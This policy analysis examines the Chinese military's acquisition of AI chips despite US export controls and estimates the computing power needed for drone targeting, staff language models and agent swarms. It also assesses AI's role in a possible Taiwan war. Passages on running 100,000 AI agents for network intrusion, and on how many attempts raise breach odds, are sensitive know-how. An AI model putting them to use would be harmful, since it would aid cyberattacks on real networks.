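Buyers adapted to the controls by asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked domestic on paper. They also bought through small intermediaries, including one-employee firms and companies that switched from trading food to selling GPUs in a single day. But WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages too, so the controls did make buying harder.

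More recent purchases are similar. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* describes purchases and rentals in 2026 by Northwestern Polytechnical University, a US-blacklisted institution that works on military aircraft and missiles. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

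| Request or purchase | Buyer | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | NUDT | 474 machines, 396 million yuan (about $55 million) | WireScreen |
| Rented GPU time | PLA Joint Logistics Support Force | 20 million yuan | WireScreen |
| Supercomputer time, with access to Nvidia V100s or A100s (July 2024) | A PLA unit | 10 million core-hours | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics (May 2025) | A PLA research laboratory | 16 H100s | McFaul and Bresnick |
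| Chips for a management school (October 2026) | Northwestern Polytechnical | 2 H200s, 874,700 yuan | Reuters |
| Rented server for fine-tuning models (January 2026) | Northwestern Polytechnical | 8 H200s for seven months, 441,700 yuan | Reuters |

Most of these are laboratory quantities. The sixteen H100s, intended for use with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, could comfortably run and adapt models of that size but could not train one from scratch in a reasonable time.

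The NUDT cluster is much larger, but its price averages about 835,000 yuan a machine. A server with eight H200s cost roughly 2 million yuan in late 2025, so many of the 474 machines probably held few or no top-end chips.

Renting chips is harder to police than buying them, because when the chips are already in a Chinese data centre and the military sends only its computing jobs, customs officers have no shipment to stop. The Joint Logistics Support Force's contract would buy about 2 million chip-hours, enough to run about 230 chips for a year. It would pay 10 yuan per chip-hour, the same price that another Chinese buyer's 2026 contract listed for the H800. Northwestern Polytechnical rented eight H200s for seven months for about the price of buying one.

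### What open records cannot show

A purchase request shows that somebody wanted something, but it does not prove that a supplier delivered it, that it worked, or that soldiers use it. The distinction matters for the WireScreen study. Its author, John Costello, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, according to Thubron in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. But *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, published by WireScreen's sister publication, The Wire China, notes that the records do not indicate whether controlled chips ultimately reached the military.

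Some of the chips have probably reached their buyers, though nobody outside China can say what share. Military units would be unlikely to keep awarding contracts for years if nothing arrived, and Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before signing.

The open records also leave out classified contracts, which may matter most. Zafar's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army Warns Report* cites a 2022 CSET study that found the PLA awarded nearly 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020. The public platform exists partly to reach companies that have never worked with the military, so it will be full of small experiments even if the PLA is also running large programmes in secret. The PLA's AI effort could therefore be much larger than the open records suggest.

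Counts of these records can also mislead, because one record may cover a single chip or hundreds, and a unit that fails to find a supplier may publish the same request again. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task because many were too vague to classify. They also withheld citations to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretation.

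### Does the PLA need American chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American technology that Washington could cut off at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*. In The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026), a company spokesperson said that China has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". Nvidia has also argued that a few dozen second-hand GPUs would not power advanced military AI.

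The part of this argument about reliance has not held up well. McFaul and Bresnick point to hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, and Reuters found 35 patent applications from the past two years in which military-linked academics cited Nvidia's A100, compared with 15 citing Huawei's Ascend. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Two days earlier, he did not repeat to the House his past assurance that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

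Gregory Allen, who once worked on military AI at the Pentagon, thinks that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China and that some have gone to military AI research organisations. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), he argues that the chips are especially valuable there because China struggles to make comparable ones.

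McFaul and Bresnick add that export controls can also hold back the PLA indirectly, which may matter more. The PLA uses models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other civilian developers, and many of those models were trained on American chips. If the controls slow these developers, the PLA will get weaker models.

But the PLA can keep every open-weight model it has already downloaded, whatever happens to China's chip supply. Slower AI progress would hurt it only in jobs that need the newest models, and spotting ships in radar images may not be one of them.

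Nvidia has the better case that the PLA doesn't need American chips, even if it wants them. If each of WireScreen's 540 records stood for a hundred A100s, which seems generous, the total would be about 18,000 H100-equivalents, since an A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power. That is less than 1 percent of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use. Huawei could supply the 18,000 from a few weeks' production.

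PLA units probably keep asking for Nvidia chips because their researchers already have code written for Nvidia's software, which is easier to use than Huawei's. Switching would take time. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

The PLA may already be switching from American to Chinese AI chips. The CSET study of 2020 contracts found that every specific AI chip they named came from an American company. By 2025 the Jamestown researchers were finding more contractors that said they used only Chinese hardware, a claim Reuters could not confirm. The patent counts may understate the change, since an application filed in 2025 can describe work done on chips bought years earlier.

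If Nvidia is right that China's own chips are enough for every military use, selling China more American chips makes little difference to the PLA. But then export controls are unlikely to contain the PLA, and home-made AI is already good enough to be a military problem. Whether Nvidia is right depends largely on how much computing power each military task takes.

### Little combat data, and little testing

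Chinese military writers worry about problems that more chips would not solve. An earlier CSET review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare found that Chinese defence experts expected several technological obstacles to hold the PLA back.

China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, so it has almost no recent combat data of its own. The PLA can still train a model to recognize American and Taiwanese ships, using photographs and radar recordings it collects in peacetime. But a model that advises a commander under fire needs examples of how enemies react, how weapons fail and how people behave in confusion, and China has to get those from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. One request that Probasco and colleagues found was for rapid translation of Ukrainian documents and images. This may be a sign that the PLA is learning from the war there,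 though they do not say what the request was for.

Simulation can produce unlimited data, but the data reflect the assumptions of whoever built the simulator. If they are wrong about how the US Navy would respond, 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds will all contain the same error, and the software may learn tactics that would not work against the real US Navy.

Testing is also weak, judging by Chinese researchers' own accounts. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations in which defence research institutes complained of unsteady response times, results that could not be reproduced when networks were under stress, and samples too small to support firm conclusions. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small unmanned vehicles. They thought V3 was a better fit, but that it reasoned less well and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as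 assigning targets too aggressively. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the researchers presumably meant a cut-down version.

These complaints date from 2025, and China's models have improved a great deal since. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but officers still have to find out how often it fails with their own sensors, in bad weather, and when an enemy is trying to fool it. A three-month prototype contract leaves little time for that testing. Short contracts could help the PLA in the long run if it learns from the failures, and Probasco and colleagues think they could speed up adoption.

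The Chinese military's suppliers may also hold it back. Many of its requests for bids require companies to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out some of the most inventive start-ups. But a reseller that recently traded food can apparently win a contract for AI hardware.

### Links between the services

The kill chain usually involves several organisations. A satellite might find a ship, a navy aircraft confirm it and the Rocket Force fire at it, so data must pass quickly between units that may use different equipment and message formats. Probasco and colleagues found requests for networks that join ground and air forces, software to move data between incompatible systems, and automatic matching of intelligence from several sources. They note that other militaries have the same difficulty.

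The requests suggest that the PLA has not solved the problem of sharing data between units. In 2024 it broke up its Strategic Support Force and created a separate Information Support Force to run its networks, which suggests that its leaders were unhappy with the old arrangement. Buying AI through thousands of small contracts may make this worse, since each unit can end up with a system that works only with its own data.

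### Purges, and whom commanders trust

Purges have disrupted the PLA's leadership. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior generals, including Lin Xiangyang, who had led the command responsible for Taiwan, and Wang Houbin, who had led the Rocket Force. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general. Corruption in weapons buying was an early focus of the purges. Li Shangfu, a defence minister who had previously run the PLA's equipment department, lost his post in 2023 and his party membership in 2024.

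Purges on this scale probably make officers cautious about approving anything new, and they remove people who know how to run a joint operation. But they have not stopped the small AI purchases. Cheung and Lau found that DeepSeek requests accelerated through 2025, while the purges were going on. The damage is more likely to appear later, when senior leaders have to choose which prototypes to buy in quantity and change how units fight to use them.

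The PLA also wants decision software partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. Chinese military newspapers have long complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI partly to make up for these weaknesses.

An officer who judges situations badly is also poorly placed to notice when the software is wrong. Some PLA researchers worry about "black-box" decisions that nobody can explain and that blur responsibility for killing. They recommend independent checks on the models and human control over their use. China's defence leaders have publicly promised to keep people in charge of weapons.

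Human control takes time, especially in the PLA, where a commander shares authority with a political commissar and party committees make the major decisions. If software proposes a target in seconds but officers then wait an hour for approval, the PLA gains little from the speed. It could let junior commanders act on the software's advice, but it would have to trust both them and the software more than it seems to now.

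## How much computing power do military uses of AI need?

Most military uses of AI need a tiny share of the computing power that Huawei makes in a year. Target recognition on 100,000 drones would take about 0.1 percent of it. But large teams of AI agents, detailed simulations and automated research have no clear upper limit and can use as many chips as a country has.

The percentages below are shares of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. As shares of the roughly 500,000 made wholly in China, they would be about 1.75 times as large.

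### Recognition on drones and missiles

A drone that picks out its own targets needs a processor on board, because an enemy can jam its link to a data centre. The processor's heaviest job is finding vehicles or ships in the camera's pictures. If the recognition software does 500,000 operations per pixel, which is towards the heavy end for this kind of program, a picture of 640 by 640 pixels takes about 200 billion operations. A processor rated at 20 trillion operations a second, running at 30 percent of that speed in practice, could handle about 29 pictures a second, which is ordinary video speed.

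So 20 trillion operations a second is a reasonable allowance for one drone. For 100,000 drones:

100,000 × 20 trillion = 2 × 10^18 operations a second

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the whole fleet has the computing power of about 1,010 H100s. Huawei makes chips with that much total computing power in about ten hours.

The drones would carry small processors rather than Ascends, but the same factories could make both. If each processor measured 100 square millimetres, somewhat less than a phone chip, a wafer would hold about 640. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, the rate implied by one reported SMIC yield, about 500 would work. The fleet would need about 200 wafers, roughly 1 percent of what China's advanced factories seem to make in a month. The processors would use ordinary memory, so the HBM shortage would not affect them. A factory could also use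 an older process, but the chips would be larger and drain the batteries faster.

A long war could use up drones quickly, and later drones might run more ambitious software. A million drones a year, each with ten times the computing power, would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Huawei's output. That is a substantial share, but it depends on both assumptions.

Training the recognition software also takes little computing power. Learning from a picture takes roughly three times as much calculation as recognizing what is in it. Training on a million pictures, 100 times each, would take about 6 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could do in two or three days. The PLA could therefore retrain its drones every week as an enemy changed its camouflage, provided it had pictures of the new camouflage.

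Older kinds of weapon need far less computing power. A 2022 article in the South China Morning Post compared the F-35 fighter's central processor to an Intel consumer chip from around 2004, made with a 90-nanometre process, which is far older than anything the American controls cover. The military commentator Song Zhongping told the newspaper that weapons designers tend to choose stable chips from earlier generations because weapons take so long to develop.

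### Satellite, radar and radio data

Suppose China photographed 10 million square kilometres of ocean, nearly three times the area of the South China Sea, at one metre per pixel. Searching those 10^13 pixels for ships, at 500,000 operations per pixel, would take 5 × 10^18 operations. A single H100 running at 30 percent of its peak speed would finish in about 2.3 hours, and fourteen could repeat the search every ten minutes. China's satellites almost certainly could not photograph that much sea so often, so a lack of pictures would limit the search long before a lack of chips did.

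A real system would need more computing power than this, because forming radar images takes extra calculation and radio signals arrive continuously. But a hundred times as much would still be only 1,400 H100s.

Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that several military uses of AI, especially image recognition, do not necessarily require advanced chips. Combining data from many sensors, supporting commanders' decisions and running language models do require them, and Bresnick expects a shortage to limit how widely the PLA can use AI for these tasks. However, a task that requires advanced chips can need only a few of them.

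### 100,000 AI agents on Ascend chips

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, running commands and reading the results. A military could use thousands of them to search software for flaws or break into networks. Figures that DeepSeek published on 1 December 2026 allow an estimate of how many chips these agents would need. According to the Chinese-language news report *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026), the figures come from DeepSeek's live service, which runs a model called V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips.

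An agent works in turns, and in each turn the chips read everything the agent has seen so far and then write its next step. DeepSeek's average request is 98,440 tokens long, but its servers have already read 97.2 percent of that and cached the results, which leaves about 2,760 new tokens. A Huawei Ascend 950DT chip that only reads can process 26,030 new tokens a second. One that only writes can produce about 6,800 tokens a second, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Each user of the live service receives about 138 tokens a second.

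DeepSeek did not publish the average length of the model's answers, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. TechNode (2026) lists off-peak prices per million tokens of 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 4 yuan for output. At those prices, a chip that only reads input earns about 159 yuan an hour, and one that only writes output earns about 98. DeepSeek's chips average 118 yuan an hour. If that average covers both groups, about a third of the chips are reading and two-thirds are writing, which implies about 1,500 tokens written per turn.

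The estimate for 100,000 agents rests on these assumptions:

- Every agent uses V4.1 Flash and writes at 138 tokens a second without a pause. Real agents also wait for their commands to finish, so this overstates the demand.
- Each turn is like DeepSeek's average request, with 2,760 new tokens to read and 1,500 to write.
- The chips run at the full speeds given above, with no spares for breakdowns or busy periods.

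The number of chips is then:

Writing: 100,000 × 138 = 13.8 million tokens a second; ÷ 6,800 ≈ 2,030 chips

Reading: 13.8 million ÷ 1,500 × 2,760 ≈ 25.4 million tokens a second; ÷ 26,030 ≈ 980 chips

The total is about 3,000 chips, equal to about 1,500 H100s, or 0.2 percent of Huawei's output. At Epoch AI's assumed price of around $20,000 for a 950DT, the chips would cost about $60 million.

The result depends somewhat on how DeepSeek divides its chips between reading and writing. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reports that the smallest efficient set-up has equal numbers for each. If the live service used that split, the same revenue would imply slower writing and shorter answers, and 100,000 agents would need about 5,200 chips.

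The 100,000 agents would use about 79 trillion tokens a day, counting cached text, which is an ordinary load for a large AI company. DeepSeek said in October that one of its clusters was serving 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption*.

### Why the real number could be much higher

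V4.1 Flash is a small, efficient model, and DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at making models run fast on Ascend chips. The table shows how the estimate changes without those advantages.

| Conditions for 100,000 agents | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, as in DeepSeek's live service | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Older 910C chips running DeepSeek-R1 at 67 tokens a second per agent | 14,200 | 10,800 | 1.2% |
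| A model as large as Kimi K3, with caching | 25,800 | 13,000 | 1.5% |
| V4.1 Flash, no caching | 36,800 | 18,600 | 2.1% |
| A model as large as Kimi K3, no caching | 465,000 | 235,000 | 27% |

The 910C row uses speeds that Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured on Huawei's own system in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Each chip read 6,688 tokens a second, and wrote 538 a second when each token had to arrive within 15 milliseconds. When the limit was 50 milliseconds, each chip wrote 1,943 tokens a second, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 at the same limit. At this slower pace, 20 tokens a second for each agent, the agents would need only about 1,600 chips but would take more than three times as long to write anything.

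The Kimi K3 rows assume that the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters a model uses per token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion when it reads and 16 billion when it writes, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). This scaling is crude but gives roughly the right size. The agents in the last row would need more 950DTs than Huawei will make this year, though the 950PR could do much of the reading.

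A military could easily end up without caching. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, a guide by the Chinese software company Alauda to running an earlier DeepSeek model on eight Ascend cards, reports a cache hit rate of zero, because the software could not reuse what it had already read. DeepSeek has published much of its own faster software, but not the cache manager behind the 97.2 percent figure, according to TecnoAndroid.

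Ordinary users also struggle with the chips themselves. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes getting two DeepSeek-based models to work on a machine with 16 Ascend 910s. Yu had to patch Huawei's software in twelve places and switch off several speed optimizations that produced errors. Under sustained load, hardware faults sometimes stopped the whole service.

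Cunningham's estimate of DeepSeek's service, made before these speeds were public, was much more pessimistic. At its rate for the older V4 Flash, 79 trillion tokens a day would take 75,000 to 115,000 chips. DeepSeek's new figures come from real traffic and are better evidence of what its own engineers can do, but a PLA unit's results might be closer to Cunningham's estimate.

### Language models for headquarters

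Officers who use a language model to summarize reports, draft orders or suggest targets need less computing power than agents do, because people spend most of their time reading and thinking. At DeepSeek's speeds, one 950DT can serve about 33 continuous streams of text, so 10,000 officers using the model at once would need about 300 chips.

Secrecy raises the number of chips needed, because headquarters with separate classified networks cannot all share one pool. Each needs its own, however few people use it. DeepSeek's smallest efficient set-up has 128 chips, so 100 headquarters with one each would need 12,800 chips, or about 6,500 H100-equivalents. That is 0.7 percent of Huawei's output, and most of the chips would be idle most of the time. A headquarters could manage with fewer, since Yu ran DeepSeek's V4 Flash on a single 16-chip machine.

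Chinese chips suit this kind of light use. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compared Huawei's 950DT with an unnamed rival chip that DeepSeek tested beside it. The rival is widely thought to be an Nvidia B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. The gap was 7 percent with 8 simultaneous users and 64 percent with 256. The loss from using Huawei's chips would therefore be small for a small headquarters but large for someone running 100,000 agents.

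### Simulation, weapons design and research

Engineers can always use more computing power for simulation, because they can add detail or test more designs. To double the resolution of a simulated airflow around a missile, they must double the number of points in each of three dimensions and usually halve the time step, which takes 16 times as much calculation.

The H100-equivalent is a poor measure of the computing power needed for physics simulations. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, which AI chips process far more slowly than the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers used for AI. China can also run simulations on ordinary supercomputers, and in 2016 it built what was then the world's fastest, using processors of its own design. One PLA unit requested 10 million core-hours, which would keep only about 1,100 processor cores busy for a year. Newer AI chips help most when engineers train a model on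 past simulations and use it to predict the results of new ones, so they don't have to run every case in full.

AI that speeds up military research could use far more computing power. A team of agents can write code, propose a material or a design, test it in simulation and start again. Each round may also involve training a small model, so demand grows with the number of ideas the agents try. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4.1 Flash matches the best models on many everyday tasks but still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Research agents would therefore probably need a model closer in size to Kimi K3, and each agent would use several times as many chips.

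| Military use | What the demand depends on | Rough size, in H100-equivalents | Chips that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition on drones and missiles | Number of weapons | 1,000 per 100,000 drones | Small 7-nanometre-class chips, or older |
| Satellite, radar and radio analysis | Area watched and how often | Tens to about 1,400 | Older AI chips |
| Language models for staff and targeting | Number of users and separate networks | 150 to 6,500 | Ascend 910C or 950 |
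| Cyber operations by agents | Number of agents and size of model | 1,500 to 235,000 per 100,000 agents | Ascend 950DT for the best speed |
| Simulation and weapons design | Detail and number of designs | No fixed limit | Ordinary supercomputers; AI chips help |
| Automated military research | Number of experiments | No fixed limit | The best available |

### The case that Chinese chips are enough

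People who think China already has enough chips for war usually start with the first rows of that table. Kumar (2025), a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argues in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that advanced chips mainly make AI cheaper. Less advanced chips can do the same work, but the user needs more of them and more electricity. Kumar thinks that network security, facial recognition, logistics and robotics can all run on fairly simple models and on chips that China can make, and that China would accept higher costs for military systems.

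Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly argues in The Washington Times (2026) that a trained model can run on less advanced chips if there are enough of them. He thinks China's main difficulties are now electricity, data centres and the skill to fit AI into real operations.

The examples support this view for a large range of uses. Suppose China wanted the 100,000 drones, the most generous allowance for satellite and radar analysis, 100 separate headquarters, and 100,000 agents running V4.1 Flash as efficiently as DeepSeek does. Together, these would need about 10,400 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, a little over four days of production.

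Kumar's argument is weaker for the hardest tasks. In late 2025 Kumar saw signs that the benefits of the most advanced models were levelling off, but those models have improved greatly since then. Several simpler models may replace one very good model in some jobs, but probably not for finding new flaws in well-defended software.

### The civilian economy wants the same chips

The first objection is that the PLA cannot have all of Huawei's chips, because Chinese companies are already short of them. After DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and several cloud companies rushed to order Ascend 950s, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. The data centre that DeepSeek plans in Inner Mongolia would alone take about half of the 950DTs expected this year. HK01 cites figures from OpenRouter, which gives developers access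 to many companies' models, that show use of Chinese models rising 49 percent in the last week of November. One week may be unusual, but use is clearly rising.

This matters little for the smaller military uses. The 100 headquarters and the 100,000 V4.1 Flash agents would together need about 15,800 Ascend 950DTs, a tenth of DeepSeek's planned site. Beijing already tells data centres which chips to buy, and in a war it could take that many from commercial users without much damage to the economy. Taking 465,000 would do far more damage, because those chips would have the computing power of 235,000 H100s, more than half of what ChinaTalk estimated China needs to run its models for all users.

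### The best models cost a lot to train

Running agents takes little computing power, but somebody must first train a good model. For staff work this is a small obstacle. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash on 45 trillion tokens, and by the same approximation as for Meituan's LongCat, the initial training took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Huawei's Horinger data centre could do that in about four days at 15 percent of its peak speed. Even if the whole training programme took five times as much computing power, the data centre could finish it within three weeks. The PLA does not need to train the model, because DeepSeek has published it.

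Training matters much more for cyber operations and research, where having the most capable model gives the biggest advantage. Such models require far larger training programmes, for which Chinese developers still rely mostly on Nvidia chips. Even with plenty of chips to run agents, the Chinese military could have weaker agents than its opponent.

### More chips buy more attempts

The other objection is that "enough" has no fixed meaning in a contest. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking into a particular network each time it tries. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

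1 − 0.999^n

That comes to about 10 percent for 100 attempts, 63 percent for 1,000, and over 99.9 percent for 10,000. If each attempt took ten hours, 10,000 attempts with V4.1 Flash would occupy about 300 Ascend 950DTs for ten hours. China could do that against a great many targets at once, so by this estimate its limited supply of chips would not protect them.

The formula overstates the attacker's chances because it treats every attempt as independent. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and if the model lacks a skill the task requires, more attempts will keep failing. In that case, a better model can help more than any number of extra chips.

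The defender can also run agents to find and fix flaws before an attacker uses them. If both sides searched the same software at random and the defender had 25 times as many agents, roughly the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, the attacker would find any given flaw first about one time in 26. Out of 100 serious flaws, the attacker would still find about four first, and it may need only one.

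## What would home-made AI change in a war over Taiwan?

AI running on Chinese chips would help China find targets faster and waste fewer missiles in a war over Taiwan. It would help more against targets on the island than against American ships and submarines. Published war games suggest that ships, missiles, fuel and ports would decide the outcome, and better software cannot quickly add to any of them.

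### What the Pentagon expects

The US Defense Department's annual report on the Chinese military, released on 23 December 2025, describes how China might force unification through an invasion by sea, missile and air strikes, or a blockade. It warns that China is preparing to "fight and win a war on Taiwan by the end of 2027", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’* (2025).

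The 2027 date is a deadline for China's military to be ready, and China may never invade. In March 2026 American intelligence agencies assessed that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification, according to The Standard (2026). That assessment is compatible with the deadline, because an army can prepare for a war that its leaders hope to avoid.

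Purges of senior officers do not seem to have stopped China's preparations. The Pentagon found that China was still moving towards its 2027 goal despite the purges (Erickson, 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, reached the same conclusion in November 2026, according to Gertz in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*.

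The commission also argues that by 2028 Xi Jinping may have a stronger military but less confidence that political and economic pressure will win Taiwan over, which would raise the risk of a quarantine or blockade. According to UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026), the commission considers the next 24 months critical, partly because Taiwan elects a president in 2028.

### Where AI would enter each kind of attack

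| Option | Jobs that AI could speed up | What China would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Missile and air strikes | Finding mobile launchers, matching weapons to targets, checking damage | Enough missiles and bombs |
| Blockade | Sorting merchant ships, spotting those that try to slip through | Ships and aircraft on patrol for weeks or months |
| Invasion | Steering groups of drones, tracking counter-attacks, hunting submarines | Landing ships, and ports or piers for supplies |

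AI would add little to strikes on Taiwan's airfields, ports and power stations, because they do not move and China has had decades to record where they are. Taiwan's truck-mounted missile launchers are harder to hit because they can hide in a tunnel or a town, drive out, fire and leave within minutes. An AI drone that circles overhead and recognizes a launcher without human help could attack before the launcher drives away.

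AI could also help decide which weapon to fire at which target. Suppose each missile has a 30 percent chance of hitting a ship. If several units fire ten missiles at the same ship, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 percent. If software splits the missiles evenly between two ships, each ship has an 83 percent chance of being hit, so the ten missiles hit 1.66 ships on average instead of 0.97. An ordinary computer can easily do this calculation, but it is harder to get navy, air force and Rocket Force units to share what they see and accept one plan, and the PLA has struggled with that.

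China's supply of weapons would limit its attacks, however good its planning. The Washington Times (2026) reports an American intelligence estimate that China has 900 short-range missiles, most of them within range of Taiwan. If China hit 1,000 targets a day, it would use up these missiles on the first day and have to rely on bombs and rockets for the remaining targets.

A blockade needs less AI than the other options. Taiwan generates about half of its electricity from imported liquefied natural gas and stores only about 12 days' supply, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China & Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* (2026). China would have to stop a small number of large, slow gas tankers, which usually broadcast their positions. Ordinary radar and patrol ships can find and stop them. If the commission is right that the risk of a blockade is rising, a blockade is the option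 that most needs watching, even though it depends least on Chinese chips.

Attacks on computer networks could support all three options by disrupting Taiwan's power grid or the ports and railways that move American supplies. Better AI would probably matter most in cyber operations, because an agent that finds a new flaw can use it at once, without waiting for a factory to build anything. But an attacker usually has to get into a network long before a war, so attacks in 2027 may rely on access that Chinese hackers already have.

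### Atlas and Jiutian

The best-known Chinese AI weapon is a drone swarm called Atlas, which state television showed in a full demonstration in March 2026. One truck carries and launches 48 small fixed-wing drones, and a command vehicle controls up to 96 at once, so one operator can control the drones from two trucks. A truck releases a drone every three seconds, according to Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), so it could launch all 48 in under two and a half minutes.

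Some of the drones carry cameras, some carry explosives and some relay radio messages. An operator can send reconnaissance drones first, or put jamming drones ahead of the attack drones. The Chinese military analyst Wang Yunfei says the drones can recognize targets, divide them among themselves and plan their routes on their own.

All 96 drones together would need slightly less computing power than one Nvidia H100 provides, using the amount allowed earlier for target recognition, so jamming is a bigger problem than chips. An enemy can block the radio link to the operator, the links between drones, and the satellite signals the drones use to navigate. A drone that loses all three must work out its position from its camera and choose a target without help. Relay drones make the links harder to cut, but an enemy can find them by their transmissions.

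The demonstration showed little about any of this. On a test range, Atlas picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets, which a random guess would do one time in three. State television would presumably not have broadcast a failure. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-linked experts.

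Even a research institute of the maker, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), warned in September that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). CETC would judge a swarm by qualities such as its ability to survive, understand its surroundings and plan. It says China is moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use, which suggests that few units have such swarms yet.

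The Jiutian is a large jet-powered drone that can carry smaller drones. Chinese state media reported its first flight in December 2025 and say it has a payload of six tonnes and a range of 7,000 kilometres. If it carried a hundred small drones, each could weigh about 60 kilograms, including its share of the launching gear. The Jiutian could bring a swarm much closer to Taiwan's east coast, or to American bases, than a truck on the mainland could. But it is big and not especially fast, so it would have to release its drones before it came within reach of modern air defences.

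Some Chinese drones are much cruder. *As China Builds Up Drone Capability* reports that the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, has identified lines of converted J-6 fighters, a 1960s design, at six air bases near the Taiwan Strait. Attacking with them would hardly require AI, but Taiwan would have to shoot them down or accept the damage, and each interceptor it fired at them would be one fewer for modern missiles.

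PLA leaders may be overrating swarms. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the PLA's heavy investment of money and thought in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones is probably skewing the lessons it draws from Ukraine and the Middle East. If so, China could enter a war with impressive swarms but too few of the simpler weapons that have mattered in Ukraine.

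### What the Iran war showed

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best recent evidence of what AI targeting can do. Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

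One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

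The cause matters for judging what China could do. If the target list contained an old record that nobody corrected, the software may have worked as designed and just passed the mistake along faster. The pace alone does not rule out careful checking. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take about 42 analysts working around the clock for a day, which a large military can staff. But the check helps only if the analyst can get a recent picture of the site and has the authority to stop the strike.

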